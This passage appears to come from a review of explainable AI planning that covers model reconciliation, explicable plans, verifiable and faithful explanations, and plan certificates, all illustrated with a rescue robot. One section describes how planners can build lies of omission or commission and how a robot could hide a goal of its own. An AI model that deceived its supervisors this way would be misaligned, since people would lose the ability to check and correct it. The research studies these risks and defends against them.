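1. Start with the human's model and an empty explanation.
2. Take the untested model with the fewest changes and find the cheapest plan in it.
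3. If the robot's plan costs the same as that cheapest plan, stop and send the changes made so far.
4. Otherwise, make a new model for each remaining difference by correcting that difference alone, add these models to the queue and return to step 2.

In the corridor example, the search begins with the supervisor's map, where B is impossible. It then tries the three maps with one correction, none of which makes B the best route, before finding a map with two corrections that does. To save time, the software first tries corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the plan that currently looks best, so it leaves door D until last.

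The search for a minimally monotonic explanation works in the opposite direction, starting with the robot's model and undoing corrections to find the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unmentioned. If the software sets door D back to open, as the supervisor believes it is, B is still the best route. If it reopens A, A becomes the best route, and if it blocks B, the plan becomes impossible. The robot can therefore leave out D but has to send the corrections about A and B. Once undoing a set of corrections spoils the plan, the software can skip every larger set that includes it. In four test problems, each with ten differences and therefore 1,024 possible models, this reduced the number examined to between 32 and 128.

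These searches are slow because each step involves solving a planning problem. In one problem about stacking blocks, the time to find a minimally complete explanation rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten. How much shorter the explanation becomes also varies. In test problems with a planetary rover, one or two facts out of ten were enough, whereas in problems about transporting goods, the explanation needed at least four of the five differences.

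Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also tried a faster approximation. It skips the search for the most efficient plan in each model and checks only that the robot's plan works, that the plan is more efficient than it was in the human's original model (or that the plan the human expected fails), and that every action in the robot's plan serves some purpose. "B is open" passes these checks, so the approximate search could stop there and leave the supervisor wondering about corridor A. Likewise, in two of the four transport problems, the search stopped at three facts although a complete explanation needed five.

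### Conforming instead of explaining

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the human expects. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, define an explicable plan as one that minimises the sum of its cost and its distance from the plan the human expects. In their example, a self-driving car changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated movements. These may be best given the car's sensors and steering, but a passenger who imagines a human at the wheel may find them reckless. An explicable plan would have the car change lanes gradually.

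Kulkarni and colleagues measure the distance between the two plans by comparing their actions, how each action makes the next one possible, and the sequence of situations each plan produces. They then have people mark each action in a set of sample plans as explicable or not, and fit a formula that predicts these marks from the distances. A plan with a good score can lose it with the final action. For example, if a car turns left into a parking space, parks and only then switches on its left indicator, that last action makes no sense to an observer. The planner therefore has to keep searching after it finds its first explicable-looking plan.

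The robot can't simply adopt the plan the human expects, because that plan may be impossible or very inefficient. In the corridor example, the supervisor expects the robot to use A, which is blocked.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches. Their planner considers plans that the robot can carry out, each paired with an explanation that makes the plan optimal in the human's model. It picks the pair that minimises

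$$|E| + \alpha\,\bigl(C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R}\bigr),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of facts in the explanation, the bracket is the extra cost of the plan to the robot, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to that extra cost.

Using corridor B requires two facts and adds no extra travel, so it scores 2. Corridor C is 4 units longer than B, but the robot only has to send "A is blocked" for the supervisor to expect it to use C, so this option scores $1 + 4\alpha$. The robot will therefore take the longer route if $\alpha$ is less than a quarter, that is, if saving one fact is worth more than four units of travel. That could be sensible when the radio link is very poor. The example also shows that even the most explicable plan may need some explanation.

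On the maps in Chakraborti and colleagues' study of this trade-off, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and required explaining 2.5 facts. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and required explaining one fact, while plans that fully matched the human's expectations had a cost of 16 and required no explanation.

Conforming also leaves the human's false beliefs in place, a drawback that the formula does not include. If the robot uses C, the supervisor will still believe that B is blocked and may later send a medic down the longer corridor. An explicable plan might also raise trust without making it more accurate. The robot chose its behaviour because it looks sensible to the supervisor, so that behaviour is weak evidence that the robot's other decisions are good.

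### When the robot doesn't know what the human believes

The original method assumes that the robot knows the human's model exactly, and that this model is written in the same formal language as the robot's own. This is plausible for a rescue robot if the supervisor is working from the original floor plan and has heard nothing since. In many other settings, the robot has to guess the human's model.

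People's beliefs about a robot can depend on its looks. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) examined what explanations people expected from three household robots that looked human to different degrees. The more human a robot looked, the more the expected explanations referred to mental capacities such as perception. Explanations from two robots with identical software might therefore have to correct different beliefs.

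Sreedharan and colleagues describe a way to explain plans when the robot is unsure of some parts of the human's model. The robot gives each of those parts a probability. With $k$ uncertain parts, the human could have any of $2^k$ models. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works.

Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the supervisor has already heard about the rubble in A. "B is open" then has a robustness of 0.7, because it is enough only if the supervisor knows about A. "A is blocked, B is open" works either way, so its robustness is 1. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation with a robustness of 1 conformant. The software can find one without testing every possible model, by checking that the plan is executable in the model where the goal is hardest to reach and optimal in the model where the goal is easiest to reach.

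The drawback is that the supervisor may hear things they already know, which Sreedharan and colleagues warn can be annoying and may reduce trust. The robot could instead ask whether the supervisor knows that A is blocked. If the answer is yes, the robot only has to send "B is open".

Some recent work uses much simpler models of what people expect. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), the robot has a list of expected next actions for each action it can take. After it opens a door, for example, people expect it to go through. The robot explains itself when its next action is not on the list. Designers can give each user a separate list. This helps a robot decide when to explain, but the list contains no costs, so it can't be used to check whether an explanation will make the plan look like the best one. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) keeps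 a fuller model of the user's expectations and measures the user's understanding by how far that model differs from the robot's own.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The robot infers what the user believes from the user's questions, without a stored model of the human. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently believes that a green cup is in view and that the robot can pick it up.

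A language model identifies the action and object in the question and compares them with the robot's records. It checks whether the records include that kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located the object in the scene, and whether the action is waiting for a precondition. The explanation comes from the first check that answers the question, for example that the robot hasn't detected a green mug.

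The user can then correct the robot. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software will change the robot's record. In the original method, the human's model always moves towards the robot's, even when the robot is wrong. But if the user is mistaken, letting them overwrite the robot's beliefs will make an accurate record worse.

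Besch and colleagues tested the software on 40 prepared exchanges, running each one three times. It gave the right explanation every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79% of the time when a precondition was missing. Its suggestions for fixing the problem were right 78% of the time. Some of the mistakes happened because the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model misread as an Ikea bag. Adding a glossary of unusual names raised the score for missing preconditions from 79% to 92%.

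These scores average grades from one of the researchers with grades from the language model that produced the answers, although the two graders agreed closely. The tests show that the software can often find the source of a disagreement, but not how this affects trust, because no user study has been done yet.

### When people don't find the best plan

The original method also assumes that the human can plan as well as the robot. A complete explanation makes the robot's plan the best one in the human's updated model, but the human still has to recognize that it is the best. This is easy with three corridors, but with fifty rooms and several blocked stairwells, a supervisor might accept every correction and still not know whether the route is good.

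Two studies provide evidence against the assumption. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) compared two models of how people work out someone's goal from their actions. One used full inverse planning, which works backwards from actions to the goal that would best account for them. It matched people's judgments less well as the task became more complex, while the fit of a model that allowed for limited reasoning did not change. In the balancing study by Chakraborti and colleagues, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map.

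One remedy, which Chakraborti and colleagues suggested in 2017, is to require only that the robot's plan be close to the best. If the supervisor accepts a difference of 2, "B is open" is enough, because B then costs 6 and A appears to cost 4. This explanation is shorter, but the supervisor still thinks A is open.

Another approach is to let the human name the alternatives. In Sreedharan and colleagues' version of the minimal explanation, the robot's plan only has to be at least as good as those alternatives, rather than every possible plan. If the supervisor asks "Why not C?", the robot only has to reply that B is open, since 6 is less than 10. If the supervisor asks "Why not A?", it has to send both facts. These explanations are shorter and more relevant, but someone who doesn't think of the right alternative won't learn about it.

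*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the question into a constraint and plans again, without updating the human's model at all. If the supervisor asked "Why not C?", the planner would find the best route through C, and the supervisor could compare its cost of 10 with the 6 for B. If the supervisor asked "Why not A?", the planner would find no route. The supervisor doesn't have to do any planning, but does have to work out which of their beliefs was wrong.

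Some robots can't always find the best plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with systems that combine discrete choices with continuous change, such as a robot that picks a route while its battery drains. Optimal planning for these systems is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. The original test for a complete explanation depends on knowing the cost of the best plan, so the test can't always be used. The paper also questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all. Such a robot could still show that its plan is better than a particular alternative.

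A person who understands why the robot rejected the expected plan may still prefer that plan. *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) describes software that first finds an ordinary explanation, then searches for changes that would make the expected plan optimal in both models and adds them to the explanation. The rescue robot might report that A is blocked and B is open, and that clearing the rubble from A would make it the best route again.

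Many changes can satisfy the same formal condition, so Caglar also explores using language models to guide the search towards plausible ones. For the planner, "the rubble in A has gone" and "the robot can drive through rubble" are equally good ways to make A usable, but a supervisor can act on only the first.

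## What makes an explanation verifiable

A supervisor who believes the robot's report that corridor A is blocked will approve the detour through B, even if the report is wrong. To catch the mistake, the supervisor needs a way to check whether the route is right. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation accompanying advice improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. By this standard, a rule, a set of weights or a paragraph of reasoning fails if the person still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

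The thesis is about people who make decisions with an AI's advice and complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld accept that engineers and auditors may need other kinds of explanation.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

The idea has a close parallel in computer science, where some problems take a very long time to solve, but a short piece of evidence called a certificate lets anyone check a proposed solution quickly. Fok and Weld's example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 50 points has $3^{50}$ possible colourings, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. To check a finished colouring, a person only has to look at each link once and see whether its two ends differ.

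Similarly, suppose an AI reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze, accept the answer blindly or ignore it. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall without exploring any dead ends. The person then accepts the answers that pass and works only on the mazes where the AI failed. Fok and Weld therefore expect the person and AI together to outperform either alone, even when the AI is less accurate than the person.

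### What a failed check shows

If the path crosses a wall, the person knows that the path is bad but not that the answer is wrong, because the maze may have another path. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability, because a path can prove that the answer is yes but not that it is no.

Proving that no solution exists takes different evidence from proving that one does. In a maze on paper, an unbroken line of wall that separates the entrance from the exit proves that no path exists, and a person can trace the wall much as they would trace a path. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) describes certificates of this kind for satellite operators, whose requests for images a scheduling program may refuse. The software forces the refused request into the schedule, which makes the schedule impossible. It then removes the other constraints one at a time, putting a constraint back only if the schedule becomes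 possible without it. The constraints that remain together rule out the request, and all of them are needed to do so. For example, they might show that only one pass over the target leaves time to send the image down to Earth, and that this pass overlaps with one that serves another customer.

Khan, who works for the company Serana AI, tested the method on one scheduling problem. All 15 constraints that the certificates cited passed the checks. In 29% of cases, a separate explanation program that did not use the solver's constraints cited a factor that wasn't the real cause. When a refusal had several causes, the program never identified the full combination. But Khan's certificates depend on the solver's model being accurate. If the model lists a ground station as closed when it is open, the certificate will pass every check even though the refusal is a mistake.

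Even in a maze, an AI's answer can be hard to verify if the question changes. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where a person wants to know which exit has the shortest path from the start. The AI names an exit and draws a path to it. The person can confirm that the path is valid and count its 40 steps, but can't tell from it how long the paths to the other two exits are. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation won't produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would.

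Their second prediction needs an extra assumption. If the three paths have 40, 55 and 60 steps, the person can compare them but has to trust that no shorter path leads to the second or third exit. The software could give a full proof by numbering every square so that the start is 0 and the numbers of connected squares never differ by more than 1. Each step then raises the number by at most 1, so an exit numbered 41 is at least 41 steps away. But to check the numbering, the person would have to look at every opening in the maze, which could take longer than solving it. Claims that something is the best are generally harder to check than claims that it works, because they are claims about every alternative.

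### Evidence that settles the answer

Two explanations can look alike even though only one lets a person verify the answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a biography that gives his birthplace. If the person trusts the biography, that sentence is enough to verify the answer. In another example, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects and the theme. But the review goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The person has to read the whole review to discover this, which was the original task.

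A reader can check Einstein's birthplace from one sentence, but has to read the whole text, including the words the AI didn't highlight, to check the reviewer's opinion.

The biography is also useful because the AI didn't write it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute an explanation and must rest on something the explanation cannot influence. If an AI invented both a birthplace and a quotation to support it, reading the quotation would not verify the birthplace. The person would have to look for the quotation in the source.

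Fok and Weld describe cases like the film review as "plausible but wrong". The AI gives a credible reason for a wrong answer, so examining the reason doesn't reveal the mistake. An AI can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose it diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung. The doctor can see that the reason is bad, but the patient may still have cancer, so dismissing the diagnosis could be a mistake. The doctor still has to read the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no time, although it is a useful warning about the AI.

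Some answers can't be verified because chance partly decides them. A judge may want to know whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release. If 30% of prisoners with the same record do so, predicting that none of them will is right 70% of the time, and no explanation based on the record can improve on that. The judge could check the 30% figure against past cases, which might be enough for a sensible decision, but it wouldn't verify whether this prisoner will commit another crime.

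Fok and Weld also say that verification is impossible when an AI's errors are random, which seems too strong. If a maze program has to draw its path, random errors are as easy to catch as any others. However, random errors prevent people from learning which kinds of case the AI gets wrong.

### Recognising a right answer

Psychologists who study groups have a similar concept, demonstrability. They wanted to know when one member who has the right answer can convince the rest. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, attribute four conditions to the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis (1986):

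1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for solving the problem.
2. The group has enough information to work out the answer within that system.
3. The members who didn't find the answer can recognise it when they see it.
4. At least one member knows the answer, and has the ability and motivation to demonstrate it. (Fok and Weld's version adds time.)

All four can fail for the rescue robot and its supervisor. They may use different names for the corridors. The camera image may show only half the hallway. The supervisor may not know how much rubble the robot can climb over. The radio link may be too slow to send the image before the supervisor has to decide. So an explanation that one supervisor can verify may be useless to another.

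Algebra problems nearly meet all four conditions, and a group will usually adopt the right answer if one member proposes it. Levine and Smith call this pattern "truth wins". On vocabulary or general knowledge questions, the right answer typically needs two supporters. Juries have no conclusive way to demonstrate the right verdict, and the larger faction usually prevails. Few tasks fully meet all four conditions, so Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a matter of degree.

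One of Laughlin's tasks is the reverse of the maze, because a test can refute a proposal but not prove it. The experimenter thinks of a rule for playing cards, such as "diamonds", and puts down a card that fits it, like the four of diamonds. The group proposes a rule and plays another card to test it. If they propose "fours" and play the four of spades, the experimenter says "no", which immediately refutes the proposal. But a card that fits doesn't prove a rule, because other rules may fit it too.

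In human groups, the strength of the argument persuades the majority, according to the studies cited in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*. Neither a speaker's confidence nor simply stating the right answer predicts whether the others will change their minds. People seem less demanding with machines. They often accept an AI's wrong answers without checking them, possibly in part because checking takes effort.

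### What checking costs

A path drawn through a maze contains no information that wasn't already in the maze. It helps because it saves work. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a general result of this kind. Let $X$ be the features of a case, $\hat{Y}$ the AI's prediction and $Z$ an explanation computed from the two. If $R$ is the best average score that an ideal reasoner could achieve with given information, then

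$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

The explanation adds nothing for someone who already has the features and the prediction and can make perfect use of them. Real people can't, so an explanation may still help them. The result also doesn't apply when the person lacks some of the features. For example, the rescue robot's image of the rubble shows the supervisor something that isn't on the map, which even an ideal reasoner could use.

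In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh effort against benefits, though not always consciously, when choosing whether to rely on the AI, solve the task alone or verify the AI's answer. On this account, people accept wrong answers because checking doesn't seem worth the effort, not because of an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

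A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the robot is right with probability $p$, solving the problem alone takes time $s$, checking takes time $v$, and acting on a wrong answer wastes time $L$. Assume that solving and checking always give the right result, and that the supervisor solves the problem alone if the check fails. The average time is $(1-p)L$ for relying on the robot without checking, $s$ for solving the problem alone, and $v + (1-p)s$ for checking. The table shows the results for a robot that is right 80% of the time and a problem that takes 10 minutes to solve.

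| Time lost on a wrong route | Time to check | Average cost of relying | Cost of solving alone | Average cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 1 min | 6 min | 10 min | **3 min** |
| 30 min | 5 min | **6 min** | 10 min | 7 min |
| 60 min | 5 min | 12 min | 10 min | **7 min** |
| 60 min | 9 min | 12 min | **10 min** | 11 min |

A one-minute check is worthwhile, but a five-minute check is worthwhile only when a mistake would have serious consequences. In the last row, checking takes less time than solving but still isn't worthwhile, because the supervisor sometimes has to do both. Checking is faster on average than solving alone only if $v < ps$, which here means the check must take less than eight minutes. This limit is lower when the robot is less accurate.

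The supervisor's trust also affects whether they check. Someone who wrongly believes that the robot is right 98% of the time will expect to lose 0.6 minutes by relying on it and 1.2 by checking, so they will skip even the one-minute check. If people trust the robot too much to check its explanation, a verifiable explanation can't correct their overtrust.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photograph of food, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. Estimating and adding up the calories in each ingredient took about as much effort as estimating the total. Explanations did reduce overreliance in their own maze experiments, where checking a highlighted path was much easier than solving a hard maze.

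The format of an explanation also affects how much effort it takes to verify. A highlighted path and a written list of moves ("left, up, right, up") can describe the same route, but the list is harder to check because the reader has to match every word to the maze. Fok and Weld suggest that even a path missing its last tenth could be useful, because it would still save most of the work.

The maze experiments were a favourable case because the simulated AI's path crossed a wall whenever it chose one of the three wrong exits and never when it chose the right one. A real system might draw a path that crosses a wall but still ends at the right exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that they used perfect explanations and don't know whether their account extends to tasks whose answers aren't certain.

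Guo and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the verifiability thesis, arguing that verifiability matches usefulness only when the explanation itself reveals the right answer. Other information can help people make better use of what they already know, for instance by indicating that the AI is unreliable. They reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, although no set of highlighted words can prove that a review is fake.

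However, highlighting random words raised accuracy by about 7 points, so a large part of the gain may have had nothing to do with what the highlights conveyed. Fok and Weld also count this experiment among those without complementary performance. The objection therefore shows that explanations can improve decisions without helping people verify anything, but not that they can make a person and an AI together perform better than the better of the two alone.

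### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Fok and Weld argue that for a single, isolated decision, it matters more that an explanation is verifiable than that it is faithful to the system's reasoning. Suppose a program guesses the right exit from the general look of a maze, and a second program then draws a path to it. The path doesn't show how the first program made its guess, but it proves that the exit can be reached. People do something similar when they reach an answer by intuition and then find an argument for it. Conversely, a printout of all the weights in a large model would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer.

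Defenders of faithfulness reply that people usually use a system more than once, so they need to learn where it fails, and an unfaithful explanation can mislead them about this. Suppose the scout robot with the faulty camera tells its teammate that it relied on its chemical sensor, when it actually relied on the camera. After two bad decisions, the teammate will start to distrust the chemical sensor, which works, and go on trusting the camera. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that language models can give plausible but unfaithful explanations, which may make users overconfident in their decisions.

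A similar problem arises in research on human groups. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022) argue that demonstrability, as psychologists originally defined it, is poorly suited to ongoing teams whose members differ in expertise and work on complex tasks. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's capabilities over time.

The most direct evidence for the defenders comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do in similar cases. They had 18 language models from 2025 answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five language models, some of them among the 18, then predicted how each of the 18 would answer a slightly different question, for example about an older patient, first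 without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raised accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, it would remove 30% of the errors, which is a gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful for predicting its behaviour than those that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

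But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women swapped places.

These results show that explanations contain information about how a system will behave, but not that people can use it to decide when to rely on the system. The predictors were language models, not people, and predicting a system's answer doesn't require knowing whether it is right. For example, a doctor who learns that a model weights age heavily also needs to know when age is a poor predictor of the disease.

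Faithfulness is also hard to verify because researchers measure it in many ways, and an explanation can pass one test and fail another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that some laws nonetheless require the stated reasons for an automated decision to reflect its real basis.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes one solution, which is to make only those claims about a system that someone can test by running it. For example, the rescue robot could report that it would have used the hallway if the rubble weren't there. An engineer could test this by removing the rubble from the robot's map and running the planner again. However, such claims convey less than a full account of the robot's reasoning. They also describe only the robot, so even if the planner chooses the hallway on the altered map, this doesn't show that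 the real hallway contains rubble.

Fok and Weld are right that an explanation can let people verify an answer without being faithful to how the system reached it, and vice versa. Defenders of faithful explanations are right that these can help people anticipate what a system will do next. But Fok and Weld believe that most tasks don't allow easy verification. If so, people will often have to judge an answer by what they know about the system that produced it. For that they need faithful explanations and a way to find out later which answers were wrong.

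## Whether a human can check an explanation of a robot's plan

A person may be unable to verify an explanation even if it is fitted to their expectations. In the corridor example, the robot reports that corridor A is blocked and that corridor B is open at a cost of 6. The supervisor, who is outside the building, can compare the routes on the corrected map and confirm that B is the best. But the supervisor can't see whether A is really blocked, and the corrected map would look the same if the robot's software had mistaken a shadow for rubble.

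### Three things to check

| What to check | In the corridor example | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The plan follows from the stated facts | If A is blocked and B is open, B is the best route | The map and some arithmetic |
| The stated facts are true | A is blocked and B is open | A view inside the building |
| The stated facts are the robot's actual reasons | The planner chose B because its map showed A blocked | The planner's records, or a chance to run it again |

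An explanation can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose the planner picks whichever route has the best radio signal, which today is B. Route A is indeed blocked and B is the best route, so the explanation is sound and true, but it doesn't give the planner's actual reason for choosing B. This does no harm today, but on the next mission the robot may take a long detour to get a better signal, and the supervisor won't expect it.

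Checking the reasoning behind a robot's plan catches mistakes in the reasoning but not false facts that the plan relies on. Suppose 20 of a robot's 100 routes are wrong, 5 because the planner miscalculated and 15 because the robot reported something false about the building. A supervisor who checks every route perfectly against the stated facts will reject the 5 miscalculated routes and accept the other 95, including the 15 based on false facts, because those would be the best routes if the facts were true. The supervisor makes 85 correct decisions, compared with 80 for accepting every route unread.

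### From expectations to calibrated trust

For model reconciliation to calibrate trust, six things have to hold:

1. The robot knows which of the supervisor's beliefs make its plan look wrong.
2. Once the supervisor corrects those beliefs, the robot's plan is the best one on the supervisor's map.
3. The supervisor can see that it is the best.
4. The supervisor can tell whether the corrections are true.
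5. The robot has not left out a fact that would make another plan better.
6. The corrections are the robot's actual reasons, so they indicate how it will choose next time.

The method guarantees only premise 2, and only if premise 1 holds. Premise 1 is false if the robot's estimate of what the supervisor already knows is wrong, and premise 3 is false if the map is too large for the supervisor to compare the routes.

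Premise 4 fails for anyone outside the building, and this failure does the most harm to a single decision. A complete explanation makes the plan look like the best one whether or not the corrections are true, so a supervisor who accepts every complete explanation will accept right and wrong plans equally often. The corrections also concern exactly the points where the supervisor's map disagrees with the robot, so the supervisor has to trust the robot over other evidence.

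Premise 5 can fail even if every statement in the explanation is true. To keep its explanation short, the robot might take corridor C and report only that A is blocked. The supervisor, who wrongly believes that B is also blocked, could check the reasoning, confirm that A is blocked and approve C, although B has a cost of 6 and C has a cost of 10.

If only premise 6 fails, the supervisor can still judge the present route correctly but may draw the wrong lesson about the robot.

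Fitting the explanation to the supervisor's beliefs does help with verification in one way. The supervisor can check whether corridor A is blocked and corridor B is open, instead of judging whether the whole route is right. With a camera in each corridor, they could do this much faster than they could survey the building.

### False corrections that work just as well

Chakraborti and colleagues noted in their first paper that a planner could deceive people if its corrections no longer had to agree with its own model.

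Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* gives an example in which a supervisor outside a building asks a robot inside for a photo of the swimming pool. The supervisor's map shows direct paths from the engine room, but rubble blocks them, so the robot plans to go through the pump and fan room. A truthful explanation has to mention rubble in two places, while a false one needs only one statement, either that rubble blocks the door between the engine room and the pool or that no such door exists. Each of these statements rules out every route the supervisor had in mind.

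The software finds these lies the same way it finds truthful explanations, by searching for changes to the human's model that make the robot's plan optimal in that model. Only the permitted changes differ. A truthful explanation moves the human's model towards the robot's. What Chakraborti and Kambhampati call a lie of omission moves it towards an empty model by removing things that the robot's model contains, such as the door. A lie of commission may also add things that the robot's model doesn't contain, such as rubble at the door.

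Lies of commission take the most computation to find. If two models differ in 10 facts, a truthful search covers at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, models. If each model contains 30 facts and the search can combine them freely, it could cover up to $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$. The larger search doesn't protect people from being lied to, because it can stop as soon as it finds one lie that works.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a "persuasion process" that starts from any plan, even a bad one, and looks for beliefs that would make it seem the best. A robot can also mislead a person without telling them anything. In another version of the example, the robot climbs over the rubble along the path the supervisor expects, so the supervisor asks no questions, but the robot's real goal is to spend the rest of the day by the pool.

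A robot's behaviour can also raise trust without giving people anything to check. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) built a controller for self-driving cars that repeatedly merge into a lane beside the same human driver. The controller estimates whether the driver sees the car as assertive or defensive and chooses manoeuvres that shape this belief, while avoiding the erratic movements that lower trust. People trusted it significantly more than controllers that maintained their influence by being unpredictable.

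Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that someone would have to program deliberate lies. The exception is omission, because the ordinary method already leaves things out when it looks for the shortest explanation. But the supervisor faces the same problem whatever the cause, because an honest robot with a faulty sensor can send exactly the same message as a lying one.

### When people accept such lies

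Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine searching a building after an earthquake. Of these, 49 judged their own behaviour towards a human teammate, 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards a human, and 48 judged their own behaviour towards a robot. In one scenario, a teammate asks about a strange route, and falsely saying that one door is blocked would be a shorter explanation than the truth.

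Participants leaned towards accepting this lie, and about 60% approved when the lie was told to a robot. This figure does not measure approval of robots that lie to people. Across all the scenarios, people judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so, and opinion was divided in both cases. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out about the false report, approval disappeared unless the teammate was a robot.

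Survey participants also judged an explanation that was true but was not the actual reason for the route. The explainer says that the two halves of the building don't connect on the upper part of the map, although this didn't affect the choice of route. When one human gave this explanation to another, more than half of participants approved and only 15% objected. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave it to a human. Many people apparently don't mind an unfaithful explanation as long as it is true.

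These answers are weak evidence about how a deceived supervisor would react. Nobody in the survey was deceived or judged the lie from the position of the person hearing it. The questions also included a justification for the lie, for example that the false information "achieves greater teaming performance".

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), a longer account of the survey, compares such robots with doctors who prescribe placebos. A placebo depends on the patient's trust in the doctor, which is likely to erode as people learn about the practice. A supervisor who works with the same robot for months is in a similar position. Chakraborti and Kambhampati recommend that designers either avoid deception or get people's consent to it in advance.

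### Cameras, independent sensors and logs

The most direct remedy is to let the supervisor check the facts. If the robot attaches a photograph of corridor A, the supervisor can judge whether it shows rubble or a shadow. This takes some bandwidth and a few seconds of attention. The supervisor can't tell from the photograph whether the robot is in a different corridor from the one on its map, or whether B is longer than reported.

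A second sensor can catch some of the errors that a photograph misses. Suppose one in five of the robot's reports of a blocked corridor is false, and the supervisor sends a drone that is wrong 10% of the time whether the corridor is open or blocked. The chance that corridor A is really open falls from 20% to just under 3% if the drone also finds it blocked, and rises to 69% if the drone finds it open.

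These figures hold only if the robot and the drone make mistakes independently. If the drone navigates by the robot's map, or the same smoke confuses both, their agreement may be very weak evidence that they are right. People may not allow for this, just as uninformative agreement between two verdicts misled participants in the used-car experiment.

Logs can help a person check the robot's actual reasons. For example, a record of the planner's inputs can show whether the map listed A as blocked when the planner chose B. Reading such a record takes expertise and time, so it is better suited to an investigation after the mission than to a decision during it. A log can also accurately record a sensor reading that was wrong.

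### Plan validators and certificates

Software, rather than a person, can check that a plan follows from the stated facts. A plan validator, a program separate from the planner, goes through the plan step by step in the model. It checks that each action is possible and that the plan reaches the goal, and it adds up the cost. It can show that B works and costs 6, but not that every other route costs at least as much.

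Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, provide a way to prove that no cheaper plan exists. The planner describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a situation and the cost of reaching it. For the corridor example, the set could contain "at the start" with any cost and "in the target room" with any cost of 6 or more. A separate program then checks three conditions:

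1. The set includes the robot's starting situation at a cost of 0.
2. No action leads out of the set. From the start, B adds 6 and C adds 10, while A is blocked.
3. The set does not include the target room at any cost below 6.

The robot starts inside the set and can never leave it, so it can't reach the room for less than 6. In realistic problems, the set is too large to list, so the planner describes it with inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. Dold and colleagues modified A*, a standard search algorithm, to write these proofs as it runs, and they describe the overhead as modest.

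The second condition assumes that A is blocked. The checker compares the proof with the robot's model, so it accepts the proof even if A is open in the real building. Certificates therefore establish premise 3 but not premise 4.

A plan is usually short, but a proof that no plan exists, or that no better one exists, can in the worst case grow exponentially with the size of the problem, as Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*. They deal with problems in which actions take time and can overlap. In their running example, someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches, so success may depend on how long a match burns.

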